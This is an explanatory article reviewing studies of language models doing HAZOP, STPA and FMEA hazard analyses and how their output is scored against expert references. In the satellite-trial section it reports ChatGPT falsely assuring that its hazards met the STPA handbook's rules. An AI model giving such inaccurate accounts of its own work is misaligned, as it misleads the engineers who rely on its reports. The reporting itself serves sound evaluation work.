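# How well language models perform HAZOP, STPA and FMEA

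## What do HAZOP, STPA and FMEA produce, and how is a language model asked to do them?

In safety engineering, hazard analysis means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers go through a design, ask what could go wrong at each point, and write down the answers and any protection the design already has. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) has long been used in aerospace and car manufacturing, and in hospitals since the 1990s. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is newer and covers software and human operators as well as hardware.

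All three methods start from a description of a system and produce text, mostly in tables. That makes them obvious tasks to try with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers have been trying this since 2023. Their results are hard to understand without knowing what a single entry in each analysis looks like.

In a small example system, a pump fills a tank with a flammable solvent. A controller reads the tank's level sensor and runs the pump until the tank is 90% full. A separate high-level alarm, with its own sensor, sits just below the vent at the top. If the pump keeps running, solvent comes out of the vent and a spark can light it. Solvent outside the tank is a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to a loss (here, a burned operator) under unfavourable conditions.

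### HAZOP

A HAZOP team works from a piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), the drawing that shows the plant's lines, valves and instruments, and divides the plant into sections called nodes. Under the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), the process designer first explains what a section is for and how it should run. The chairperson then takes the group through a list of guide words such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse* and *other than*. Combining a guide word with a process parameter gives a *deviation*, a departure from the design intent such as "no flow" or "high level". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, which safeguards exist and whether they are enough. After the last guide word, someone highlights the line on the drawing and the team moves to the next one.

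One deviation with its cause, its consequence and its safeguards makes a HAZOP scenario. For the tank:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level | Level sensor stuck at a low reading, so the controller keeps the pump running | Solvent overflows through the vent and may ignite | High-level alarm on a separate sensor; operator stops the pump by hand |

The alarm needs to be separate because one wired to the stuck sensor would stay silent while the tank overflowed. The Department's sample worksheet, for an imaginary refinery, has almost the same row. A level controller fault causes a high level in a distillation column, and the imaginary team recommends an alarm independent of that controller. For a low level in the same column, which has no dangerous consequences, the team accepts an alarm that shares the controller's instrument.

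The worksheet omits much of the discussion. The team drops causes it finds too unlikely and consequences it finds trivial, and the Department accepts minutes that record only the key findings, provided they include the safeguards. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers the study from definition and preparation to follow-up and gives examples from various applications. Guide words are also used well outside chemistry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies them to an underwater robot, where "no action" means that the vehicle drifts with the current.

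### STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, motivate STPA with accidents in which no part failed. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent, their sensors gave a false touchdown signal. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground.

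So the analyst studies how the system is controlled. STPA has four steps. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what commands what and which feedback comes back. Next comes the search for *unsafe control actions* (UCAs), commands that lead to a hazard in some context. Last, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each UCA could come about, or how a correct command could go unexecuted. One chain for the tank runs like this:

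- **Loss L-1:** injury or death.
- **Hazard H-1:** solvent escapes from the tank [L-1].
- **UCA-1:** the controller keeps the pump running after the level has passed 90% [H-1].
- **Causal scenario:** the controller averages the sensor readings over two minutes to smooth out ripples. A new, faster pump fills the last tenth of the tank in forty seconds, so the average still stands at 85% when solvent reaches the vent [UCA-1].

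In this example, the tank overflows even though the sensor, controller and pump all work as specified. A HAZOP team might identify this accident by asking about "high flow", while an STPA analyst identifies it by asking why the controller's internal model of the tank could be wrong.

The brackets link each item to the one above it, so a reviewer can follow any scenario back to a loss. A UCA has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. The context is essential, since engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of UCA and call the list provably complete. For the command "run pump" and the hazard of escaping solvent:

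| Type of UCA | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | None: a pump at rest cannot overfill the tank |
| Given | The controller runs the pump when the tank is already full |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller starts the pump before the operator has closed the drain valve |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller keeps the pump running after the level has passed 90% |

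A cell can validly be empty or contain several UCAs, so two competent analysts can produce lists of different lengths for the same system.

### FMEA

An FMEA begins with the parts. The team goes through the components, or the steps of a process, and asks how each one can fail and what follows. The tank's level sensor gives this row:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
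|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Stuck low | Pump does not stop; solvent overflows and may ignite | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |

The last column is the *risk priority number*, the product of the three scores, each usually from 1 to 10:

$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detectability} = 9 \times 3 \times 7 = 189$$

Despite its name, the detectability scale gives high scores to failures that are hard to detect. A 7 is reasonable for the stuck sensor because its reading looks normal, so nobody notices the failure until the separate alarm sounds with the tank nearly full. Teams use the RPN to decide which failures to deal with first.

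The scores are ranks, and Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that multiplying ranks has no mathematical justification. The sensor's RPN would still be 189 if its severity were 7 and its detectability 9, although the accident would be milder and harder to catch. An extra point of occurrence would add 63 to the sensor's RPN, while an extra point of severity would add only 21.

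FMEA by design considers failures one at a time, and the New South Wales Department of Planning warns that it does not find combinations of failures well. The scenario with the faster pump would not appear in an FMEA, because no component fails.

### Who does the work, and why they want help

The Department recommends a HAZOP team of about five to eight people, typically an independent chairperson who knows the method, the engineers responsible for the design, the process, the electrical systems and the instruments, and the manager who will run the plant. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, accepts both HAZOP and FMEA. It does not name STPA but allows "an appropriate equivalent methodology". Whatever the method, the team must have expertise in engineering and operations, and must include an employee who knows the particular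 process and someone who knows the method. A team must also update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years.

On a large plant, this takes the team weeks. The Department advises half-day sessions when a study runs over several days because the work is dull. Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024), in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools*, add that companies depend on experts who are retiring and taking their knowledge with them.

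STPA has a similar problem, although its inventors, Leveson and Thomas, describe it as much cheaper than the older methods. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, call it "systematic, exhaustive, and tedious" and regard its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there. Shebl and colleagues found that even expert FMEA teams had missed failures, so experience does not guarantee a complete list.

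### What goes into the model and what comes out

The simplest input is a written description. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes a water heater for STPA in four parts: a list of the elements, short sentences stating every relationship between them, the assumptions, and the hazards. A description of the tank would begin "Consider a system consisting of a controller, a pump, a tank and a level sensor" and then give a sentence for each signal and each flow.

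Small choices of wording in a prompt can affect the model's answers. Diemert and Weber wrote "dangerous event" where an STPA analyst would write "hazard", in case the model had learned other definitions of that word. The Department's HAZOP glossary, for example, defines a hazard as a kind of deviation, while Leveson and Thomas define it as a state of the system. Diemert and Weber also told the model that there were no further dangerous events. In preliminary trials without that statement, ChatGPT brought up others, such as the water freezing.

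They then turned the STPA guide phrases into questions, one for each combination of phrase, command and dangerous event. For the tank, one question would be "Could the controller running the pump for too long result in solvent overflowing the tank?" The model answers each question in a paragraph, and the analyst decides what belongs in the analysis.

Plants are harder to describe this way because most of the information is in the P&ID, though someone can type it out. HAZOP AI, a tool from the Scottish company Salus that Elhosary and colleagues reviewed, takes written descriptions of a node's process and equipment, and its users asked for graphical P&IDs. Other developers try to connect the model to the drawing itself. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) presents ChatP&ID, a system that lets a language model work with P&IDs. The choice of input affects what a test measures, because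 an engineer who turns the drawing into clean sentences has already done part of the job that a HAZOP team does itself.

The prompt can also include instructions for the method. A worksheet template sets the columns the model has to fill, and handbook pages supply the definitions and rules. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a short fill-in prompt that names the command, its sender and its receiver, and asks for unsafe control actions (UCAs) of every type, each with its context and its link to a hazard. Without such guidance, the model has to rely on what it learned about STPA in training.

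Language models produce anything from a few paragraphs to a complete study. The Salus tool returns relevant past incidents, questions for the team to raise, and a filled-in HAZOP table. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks through software tools, do chemical engineering. For an ammonia plant, an agent produced a HAZOP file with 16 nodes, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios, and rated the risks against an assumed matrix. Every entry is marked "proposed", and no team of people who know the plant has met to discuss them, though the Department and OSHA both treat that meeting as the core of a HAZOP.

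### Alone, led or corrected

Qi and colleagues tested ChatGPT under three very different amounts of supervision, on a car's automatic emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand.

In the loosest arrangement, the expert sends one brief instruction that names the system and the method, and the model does the rest. For the tank, the model would have to guess anything the instruction left out, such as which losses count, how the controller works and whether there is a separate alarm.

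The expert can instead lead the model through the method in five or six exchanges, asking for the hazards, then the control structure, then the UCAs, and so on. In this version the expert does not check the answers along the way, so an early mistake carries forward. For example, if the list of hazards leaves out escaping solvent, the later UCAs cannot be linked to that hazard.

Of Qi and colleagues' arrangements, the one that demands the most time and skill has about as many exchanges, but the expert analyses each answer, corrects it using knowledge of the system, and bases the next question on the corrected version. Because the finished analysis is joint work, a good one is weaker evidence of what the model could do by itself.

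By 2026 some developers had ordinary software direct the analysis. In the STPA tool that Tetteh and colleagues built, the model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure freely. The program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and UCA type, and the model must fill each slot with a UCA or explain why none applies. In the tank example, it could not skip the slot for "not given". Automatic checks flag vague wording and unverified standards, and the program blocks the PDF report until the draft passes or the engineer records a reason for overriding the checks. The slots ensure that the model addresses every combination in the control structure, but its answers can still be wrong, and a controller that it left out of the structure gets no slots.

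## How is a model's hazard analysis scored against an expert's?

Most tests compare the model's output with a *reference analysis* of the same system made by experts. Judges, usually engineers, decide for each item in the model's output whether the experts also identified it. An item can be a HAZOP scenario, an unsafe control action or a failure mode. The scores are calculated the same way for all three, so "hazard" here means any of them.

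Some researchers score the output without a reference analysis by having experts label each item right or wrong. The experts can also label single words, so that a paragraph with one false clause still gets most of its credit. The output's *validity* is the share of items that are correct for the system being analyzed. Validity doesn't measure what is missing, so a model that names one correct hazard and nothing else has a validity of 100%.

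### A worked example

Suppose experts have listed 20 hazards for a small chemical plant. A model gets the same description of the plant and returns 30 items, which the judges sort into four groups:

- 12 match a hazard in the reference, each a different one.
- 6 are duplicates, which repeat a valid item from elsewhere in the model's list.
- 5 are valid but absent from the reference. These are *new hazards*.
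- 7 are invalid. One of them describes a failure of the nitrogen supply, and the plant has no nitrogen supply. That makes it a *fabricated hazard*.

| Measure | Formula | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | matched reference hazards ÷ all reference hazards | 12/20 = 60% | Hazards missing from the reference; errors and padding in the model's list |
| Precision against the reference | matching items ÷ all items | 12/30 = 40% | The worth of new hazards, which count as errors |
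| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.48 | Whether low recall or low precision is to blame |
| Validity without duplicates | valid items ÷ all items, after removing duplicates | 17/24 = 71% | Everything the model missed |

Precision counts the five new hazards as errors, just like the seven invalid items, and this lowers F1 too. Deleting the five new hazards would make the analysis worse, but it would raise precision to 12/25, or 48%, and F1 from 0.48 to 0.53. F1 is a sensible measure when the reference is complete, but a reference list of hazards rarely is.

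Duplicates distort validity in the other direction, by raising it. They are correct statements, so a judge who leaves them in gets 23 valid items out of 30, or 77%, and the repetition adds six points to the model's score. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, make the duplicate rate a separate measure in their plan for testing models on medical devices. In the example it is 6/30, or 20%. Producing more hazards would not be enough to pass their test, which would also count the claims that the supplied documents do not support and the time experts spend accepting, correcting or rejecting items.

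All these measures give every hazard the same weight, so the model's scores would be the same whether the eight reference hazards it missed were all minor leaks or included an explosion.

### Matching by software

Using a program to measure how similar the model's text is to the expert's is faster than judging by hand, but it can score a false answer above a correct one. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the word sequences that two texts share. For the overflowing solvent tank, the reference might read "the level sensor sticks low and the pump keeps running". Changing "low" to "high" leaves nearly all the words matching but makes the sentence false, because a high reading makes the controller stop the pump. "Solvent goes on flowing in because a false reading hides the rising level" is correct but shares almost no word sequences with the reference.

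More elaborate measures can fail too. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) used documents that a team of systems engineers had written as a teaching case for the US Defense Acquisition University. They set out the requirements and cost limits for Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned vehicle that finds landmines. These are not hazard analyses, but the scoring problem is the same. The study split the documents into 52 passages, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude write each passage from a prompt, and compared the results with the originals using MAUVE. This measure treats two collections of text as statistical distributions and scores them from 0 (easy to tell apart) to 1 (identical).

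With the first set of prompts, all three models scored 0.0000, meaning their text was obviously artificial. More specific instructions about content raised no score above 0.0003. With the third set, GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.97 and Claude 0.99, meaning their text was almost indistinguishable from an expert's. The main change in that set was a limit on length, such as "no more than four sentences", which accounted for nearly all of the increase.

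Topcu and colleagues then read the best-scoring set, Claude's, by hand. Two coders worked independently and a third analyst combined their findings. They found three kinds of fault:

- **Unsupported numbers.** Asked for the cost of one vehicle, Claude gave a limit of $383 million. The experts had written $0.60 million. For the cost of owning the whole fleet, Claude gave $25 million and the experts $3.5 billion. One vehicle would therefore cost fifteen times as much as the fleet.
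- **Premature requirements.** The experts asked only that the vehicle comply with environmental law. Claude specified operation from -20 to +60 degrees Celsius, with no source for the figures. More than half of its answers to 35 questions of this kind had the same fault.
- **Excessive demands.** Claude required the vehicle to run for 96 hours without resupply, which nothing in the prompt called for, and to protect soldiers and civilians from disease and natural disasters.

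The cost estimates had the right format and jargon, down to the fiscal year. MAUVE cannot catch bad estimates like these because it compares the two collections as wholes and does not compare each answer with its expert counterpart. Shuffling all 52 answers would leave the score unchanged. Newer models had already replaced the ones tested when the paper came out, and they may well write better cost estimates, but the measure still has this weakness. A similar gap between similarity and validity appears in HAZOP worksheets.

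Researchers now often use another language model to do the matching, since it can recognise the same hazard in different wordings. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,000 cases from the car industry. Its judge model receives the driving situation, the expert's text and the tested model's text, and scores the tested model's text from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether the chain of causes fits the situation. On a sample of 180 outputs, the judge's scores correlated strongly with those of certified safety engineers (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.95). To check whether the judge, a Qwen model, favoured other Qwen models, the researchers also tried a GPT judge, which agreed with the engineers about equally well.

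That is good evidence that the judge ranks answers much as engineers do. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, since a judge that was always one point too generous would still have a perfect correlation. Tetteh and colleagues ran into this difference when they had a second model judge the output of their STPA tool. The second judge supported the same conclusion about the experiment but disagreed on the absolute counts. Over 270 judgements, agreement was only 0.39 on the kappa scale, which corrects for luck:

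$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If two judges each accept half of the items, they will agree on half by chance, so a kappa of 0.39 means they agree on about 70%. Model judges therefore seem safer for comparing two systems than for counting the hazards one system found.

A judge model also needs a rule for what counts as the same hazard. In *EMBGuard* (2026), a study of household robots, the judge mainly checks whether the tested model's answer and the reference concern the same object. In one scene, the reference hazard is a pair of open scissors on a sofa cushion. The tested model answered that scissors and a book were on the cushion, and the judge marked this correct, although it does not mention that the scissors are open.

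### Comparing risk ratings

FMEA teams and some others also rate each hazard, and these ratings need separate measures. The simplest is accuracy, the share of hazards that the model and the experts rate the same. Accuracy is misleading when one rating is much more common than the rest. If experts rate 80 of 100 hazards as low, a model that rates everything low is 80% accurate but useless for telling hazards apart. *Macro-F1* reduces this problem by computing F1 for each rating separately and averaging the results. With four possible ratings, the same model has a macro-F1 of 0.22.

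The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. Wu and colleagues had nine models assign the risk classes of ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest accuracy, 53%, but GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1, 0.261, with an accuracy of only 42%. Qwen reached 53% with prompts that asked the models to write out their reasoning first, which more than doubled its accuracy. Across all nine models, the same prompts raised the share of hazards wrongly placed in the lowest class from 15% to 41%, an error that a safety engineer would consider much worse than rating a hazard too high.

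For FMEA, comparing the severity, occurrence and detectability scores separately is better than comparing their product, the RPN, because, as Shebl and colleagues point out, 24 different combinations of scores give an RPN of 72.

A single expert's scores are an unreliable standard for judging a model. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, where staff first scored 34 failure modes individually. For 17 of them, the scores on at least one of the ten-point scales differed by more than 5. The staff then met to discuss these cases and agreed on final scores. A model's score that is three points from the agreed score may therefore be closer to it than some of the staff's initial scores were.

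### How one answer can get several scores

In the worked example, whether the experts or the model scores higher can depend on how finely the judge divides hazards. Suppose the six "duplicates" are more detailed versions of hazards already on the list. For instance, the experts wrote "level measurement fails", and the model listed a stuck sensor, a broken wire and a drifting sensor. A strict judge counts these as one match and two duplicates. Under the strict count, the two sides together found 25 hazards, of which the experts found 20 (80%) and the model 17 (68%). A lenient judge counts all six duplicates as new hazards, which raises the number of new hazards from 5 to 11 and the total to 31. The experts then have 20 of the 31 (65%) and the model has 23 (74%).

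How the experts group hazards in the reference can shift the score in the same way. If they had listed four of the hazards the model missed as one entry, the reference would have 17 hazards, and the model's recall would rise from 60% to 71%.

Matching hazards is difficult even between two lists written by people. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had two groups of staff analyse the same London service, which monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Each group had five members from the same mix of professions, and the same experienced facilitators led both groups on the same day. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, structured brainstorming based on "what if" questions, and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72.

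Two researchers then compared the lists. Their first attempts agreed with a kappa of 0.48, and they added a category for partial matches. For example, the FMEA list included a failure to identify patients' special requirements, while the SWIFT list included only a failure to identify their transport needs. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match in the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. The FMEA group found 28% of the SWIFT risks counting only full matches, or 46% counting partial matches too. A language model with the same recall would look poor, even though the people in the FMEA group work in the service.

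Judges may also treat an item differently when they know that a machine wrote it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had people choose between human and AI versions of literary passages. They chose the AI version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped. AI judges showed the same bias more strongly. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on 150 conference papers, varying only the statement on AI use. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said that the authors had used no AI.

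These numbers are not a reliable guide to hazard analysis, where a claim is easier to check than a literary style. Researchers judging a tool they built may also have the opposite bias and favor it. The remedy is to mix the model's items with the experts', put them all in the same format and hide their origin. Topcu and colleagues did not do this, and their coders knew they were reading machine output. The $383 million vehicle would be an error either way, but a blinded coder might have judged the excessive demands less harshly.

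The reference analysis may also be in the model's training data. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that many relied on public or small case studies. If a model has learned a published analysis of the same system, high recall may reflect memorization. Hazards that aren't in the reference analysis could also be memorized, from another published analysis that the testers have never seen. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend unpublished or newly built cases, but concede that the training data could still contain related material. Testers could also alter a published design so that the old answer becomes wrong. For example, if they remove the separate high-level alarm from the tank and the model still lists it as a safeguard, the model may be repeating a published analysis, which a recall score alone would not show.

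### The hazards that nobody listed

In the worked example, the experts found 20 of the 25 hazards known to either side (80%), and the model found 17 (68%). This comparison is fairer than recall because it gives the model credit for its new hazards. But both percentages are upper limits, because the 25 don't include hazards that neither side thought of. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports the same limitation for literature searches. Its 316 relevant records all came from the study's own searches, so it could not count the relevant records that every searcher missed.

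Biologists face this problem when they count animals, and their answer is *capture-recapture*. Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish entering a Danish fjord. Since 1992, software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects an inspection left behind. For the plant, the reasoning goes like this. The model found 12 of the experts' 20 hazards, or 60%. If the experts' list is a fair sample of all the hazards in the plant, the model should have found about 60% of those as well. It found 17 in total, and 17 is 60% of 28:

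$$N \approx \frac{n_{\text{expert}} \times n_{\text{model}}}{n_{\text{both}}} = \frac{20 \times 17}{12} \approx 28$$

About three hazards would then have escaped both sides. This simple formula gives no idea of its own accuracy, as Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, complain. They derive a better estimate for the number of missed items:

$$\frac{(n_{\text{expert}} - n_{\text{both}} + 1)(n_{\text{model}} - n_{\text{both}} + 1)}{n_{\text{both}}} = \frac{9 \times 6}{12} = 4.5$$

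Their formula for the standard deviation gives 3.6. With lists this short, one missed hazard and eight missed hazards are both quite plausible.

Invalid items have to be removed before the total is estimated. If the seven invalid items stayed in the model's list, the estimate would be 20 × 24 / 12 = 40. A false item adds to the count of one list and can never appear in the other, so it always inflates the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a search for unused parts of a very large computer-checked proof, and compares false items to the "ghost" animals that appear when biologists misread a genetic sample.

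A more serious problem is that the method assumes the searches are independent and all hazards are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is safe for an expert and a model, because the model learned about hazards largely from what engineers have written. Suppose the plant has 45 hazards. Ten are obvious, and the experts and the model find all of them. Of the 35 obscure ones, the experts find 10 and the model finds 7. By chance, they would share about 10 × 7 / 35 = 2 of these. The experts then have 20 hazards, the model has 17, and 12 are on both lists. These counts match the worked example, so the formula still gives 28, and nobody could tell from the two lists alone whether the plant has 28 hazards or 45.

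Statisticians disagree about whether to publish an estimate in this situation. Webster and Kemp think a rough lower bound is better than no estimate. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) argues that researchers should publish an estimate only if they can justify the assumption behind it, because different assumptions can fit the same data perfectly and give very different totals. For hazards, 28 is a reasonable minimum if the experts and the model tend to think of the same ones, but it is too high if they were looking in different places, for instance if the experts concentrated on pipes and valves and the model on software.

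Two groups can miss the same risks, as they did at the warfarin clinic. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that the service had about 190 risks, far more than either group had found. Earlier investigations of incidents there had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a central problem, but both groups largely left it out, and neither mentioned hygiene or the handling of needles. Both had worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, which covered only what the service controlled. A model given the same system description as the expert team will have the same boundary.

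Incident records provide an independent check on experts' lists. Shebl and colleagues compared the failures listed by two hospital FMEA teams with 22 reported incidents involving the same two antibiotics. Nine of the incidents were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those were omitted doses. Incident records are also incomplete, because they contain only events that have already happened and been reported. A rare explosion will usually be missing from both the records and the experts' list.

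### When is a new hazard the model's contribution?

New hazards are the most attractive result a test can produce, and the easiest to overstate. Before crediting one to the model, a tester should be able to show four things:

1. **It is valid.** People who know the system agree that it could happen there.
2. **It is in scope.** If the experts agreed at the start to leave out sabotage, a model that lists sabotage has not outdone them. (The clinic's experience is a reason to write such items down anyway, in case the scope was wrong.)
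3. **It is not a finer version of an old item.** The tester should also ask whether the experts discussed the hazard and dropped it, since HAZOP minutes often record only the key findings.
4. **A second expert session would not have found it.** The reference is the work of one group on one occasion, and another group would have added something too.

The last condition is by far the hardest to meet. In the clinic, 42 of the 72 FMEA risks had no match, even a partial one, in the SWIFT list. If a language model had produced the FMEA list and been scored against the SWIFT list, 58% of its findings would have counted as new. In fact, people found those risks by using a different method and spending four more hours.

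*Beyond Words* (2024), a study of security risks, comes closer to a proper comparison because it scored human experts and models against the same reference. The experts were more accurate but added no new risks in any scenario. The basic models added some in 18% of scenarios, and models that could look up documents did so in 52%. These experts missed risks in this exercise that the models found, but that does not establish the study's conclusion that language models can discover risks that humans could not. The result still favours the models, though it contrasts with the clinic, where a second group of people added a great deal.

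At the plant, the experts found 12 of the model's 17 valid hazards, or 71%. A second team that was equally good and fully independent should also find about 71% of the five new hazards, leaving roughly one or two that only the model found. The real number could be higher, because hazards that one team has missed are probably harder to find than average, and a second team might miss them too. A second session with different people who haven't seen the model's list would show the real number.

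## Can a model begin an STPA by naming the right hazards?

An STPA starts from a short list of hazards, which Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping to about seven to ten. Every unsafe control action (UCA) found later must link to at least one of them. If a hazard is missing from the list, the analyst has no reason to ask which commands could cause it.

In the solvent tank example, the "not given" cell of the UCA table was empty because a pump at rest cannot overfill a tank. But if the solvent also cools a reactor downstream, an empty tank is dangerous, and a pump that never starts is a UCA. An analyst who forgot to list loss of cooling as a hazard would still leave that cell empty, and the table would look complete. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built around newer models does not solve this problem. Its slots begin only at the UCA step, and "a pump at rest cannot overfill the tank" would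 be a good reason for marking this slot as not applicable.

According to Leveson and Thomas, if an analyst thinks of an important UCA that fits none of the hazards, a hazard is probably missing and the analyst should revise the list. But this check works only if someone thinks of that UCA. Some tests supply the hazards in advance, as Diemert and Weber did for their water heater, so they cannot show whether a model would have named those hazards itself.

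### What counts as a hazard in STPA

In STPA, a hazard has to be a state of the whole system that the designers want to prevent and can do something about. Leveson and Thomas's formula for a hazard has three parts: the system, the unsafe condition and the link to losses. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" has the first two, and the analyst adds the losses in brackets. "Engine failure" and "hydraulic leak" do not qualify because they are possible causes of a hazard.

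Listing component failures as hazards can make the analysis miss accidents in which no component fails, which STPA was meant to catch. If the tank's list said "level sensor failure" instead of "solvent escapes from the tank", the accident with the faster pump would have no hazard to link to, because no component failed in it.

People make this mistake too. Leveson and Thomas warn that professionals who know other hazard analysis methods sometimes list failures where STPA requires system states.

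### Thomas's satellite trial

John Thomas of MIT had heard of teams using ChatGPT for STPA on safety-critical systems, but he could not find a careful study of whether this worked. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024), he uploaded the STPA handbook to the newest version of ChatGPT at the time and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite.

None of the hazards in the first answer met the handbook's definition. One was a malfunction of the thermal control system that overheats or chills the satellite's components, and many others were similar. Thomas asked again, telling ChatGPT that the system was the satellite and that it should follow the STPA syntax. One of the revised hazards was "Satellite's onboard processing unit fails to execute command and control operations correctly", which names the satellite but still describes a component failure.

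Thomas compared the answers with a list from earlier human analyses, which had three hazards:

- The satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to radiated, toxic or energetic emissions.
- The satellite enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit or flight path.
- The satellite cannot collect or return its mission data.

The last of these is almost identical to an example in the handbook, "Satellite is unable to collect scientific data". The handbook ChatGPT had just received therefore contained a sample answer for a very similar system, but ChatGPT still began with component failures.

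The session took 22 prompts, about two hours and 6,400 words, and ended with two one-sentence hazards. Some of the experts' items appeared only after coaching, and others never did.

Most of that time went on corrections that did not carry over. When Thomas asked ChatGPT to start over, it only made small changes to its original answer. It fixed the mistake he pointed out but left related ones alone, and it stopped following handbook rules he had already reminded it of. General explanations of what was wrong had little effect. Dictating the exact words to change worked very well, but this requires an expert who already knows the answer.

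Thomas set the session beside what he typically sees when an STPA expert guides a motivated learner, such as an engineer or a graduate student, through the same part of the method:

| | Learner | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of expert review | 1 to 3 | 22 |
| Time to learn this part of STPA | 20 to 30 minutes, once | None counted |
| Time to do the analysis | 10 to 20 minutes | About 120 minutes |
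| Expert's time | 10 to 20 minutes | About 120 minutes |

Thomas concludes that ChatGPT took about ten times as long as a person, not counting the time the person spends learning the method. A complete beginner needs 30 to 50 minutes including learning, so for a first analysis ChatGPT took two to four times as long. The expert's time matters more, because people usually bring in a model to save it, and ChatGPT took six to twelve times as much of it as a learner would. However, the human figures are Thomas's typical values, not timings of a learner who analyzed the same satellite.

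This result comes from a single conversation with ChatGPT about a generic satellite. Thomas used plain prompts to match what others had proposed, and says he did not try prompts engineered for STPA. A prompt that spelled out the three-part formula and gave a few right and wrong examples might have saved much of the two hours. He also expected ChatGPT to improve.

Thomas wrote the prompts, judged the answers knowing where they came from, and co-wrote the handbook he judged them against. This matters little for the main finding, because listing a thermal control malfunction as a hazard breaks a written rule, and a blinded judge applying the handbook would reject it too. It matters more for his looser impressions, such as his view that ChatGPT resembled a student doing the bare minimum.

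### Assurances that the method was followed

After the second attempt, ChatGPT wrote that its hazards focused on system states, as the guideline required, and that each one identified the system, the unsafe condition and, "implicitly", the losses. The first claim was false, and the handbook requires the link to losses to be explicit. Thomas also warns that ChatGPT's feedback can list the handbook's common mistakes correctly and then wrongly claim that it avoided them. A correct list was therefore not good evidence that ChatGPT understood the mistakes, though it would be from a human colleague.

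Thomas then applied STPA to the expert's use of ChatGPT, treating the expert as the controller and ChatGPT as the controlled process. One unsafe control action (UCA) is that the expert accepts wrong or incomplete results. One possible cause is that the expert receives so much text so quickly that he or she resorts to looking for familiar human errors and misses unfamiliar ones. Another is that the expert believes ChatGPT's assurances.

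Thomas worries most about teams that are new to STPA and use ChatGPT to speed up the analysis. Most of its wrong answers would probably look reasonable to people without training, so the team and its managers could believe the analysis had worked. The trial included no novices, so this is still a prediction, but the first satellite list makes it easy to believe. A thermal control malfunction is a real danger to a satellite, so a reader who does not know the rule would see nothing wrong with listing it as a hazard.

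A human team can also use STPA's terms without following its method. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe their audit of a multi-year, government-funded STPA of an important information system. The engineers were talented and highly educated, but they had no formal STPA training and no experienced facilitator. The auditors scored the work from 0 to 3 on 70 items drawn from SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA. Fifty-seven items scored 0 and none scored 3. The team used STPA's terms but skipped most of the activities the standard requires. The standard was only published in March 2025, which explains some of the zeros, but the auditors also found that the team had done STPA incorrectly and incompletely.

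ChatGPT did much worse than Thomas's learners typically do, but those learners had an expert at their side. His comparison doesn't show whether ChatGPT would also do worse than engineers working from the handbook without an expert, and the audit suggests that those engineers might not do well either.

### Other tests of systems thinking

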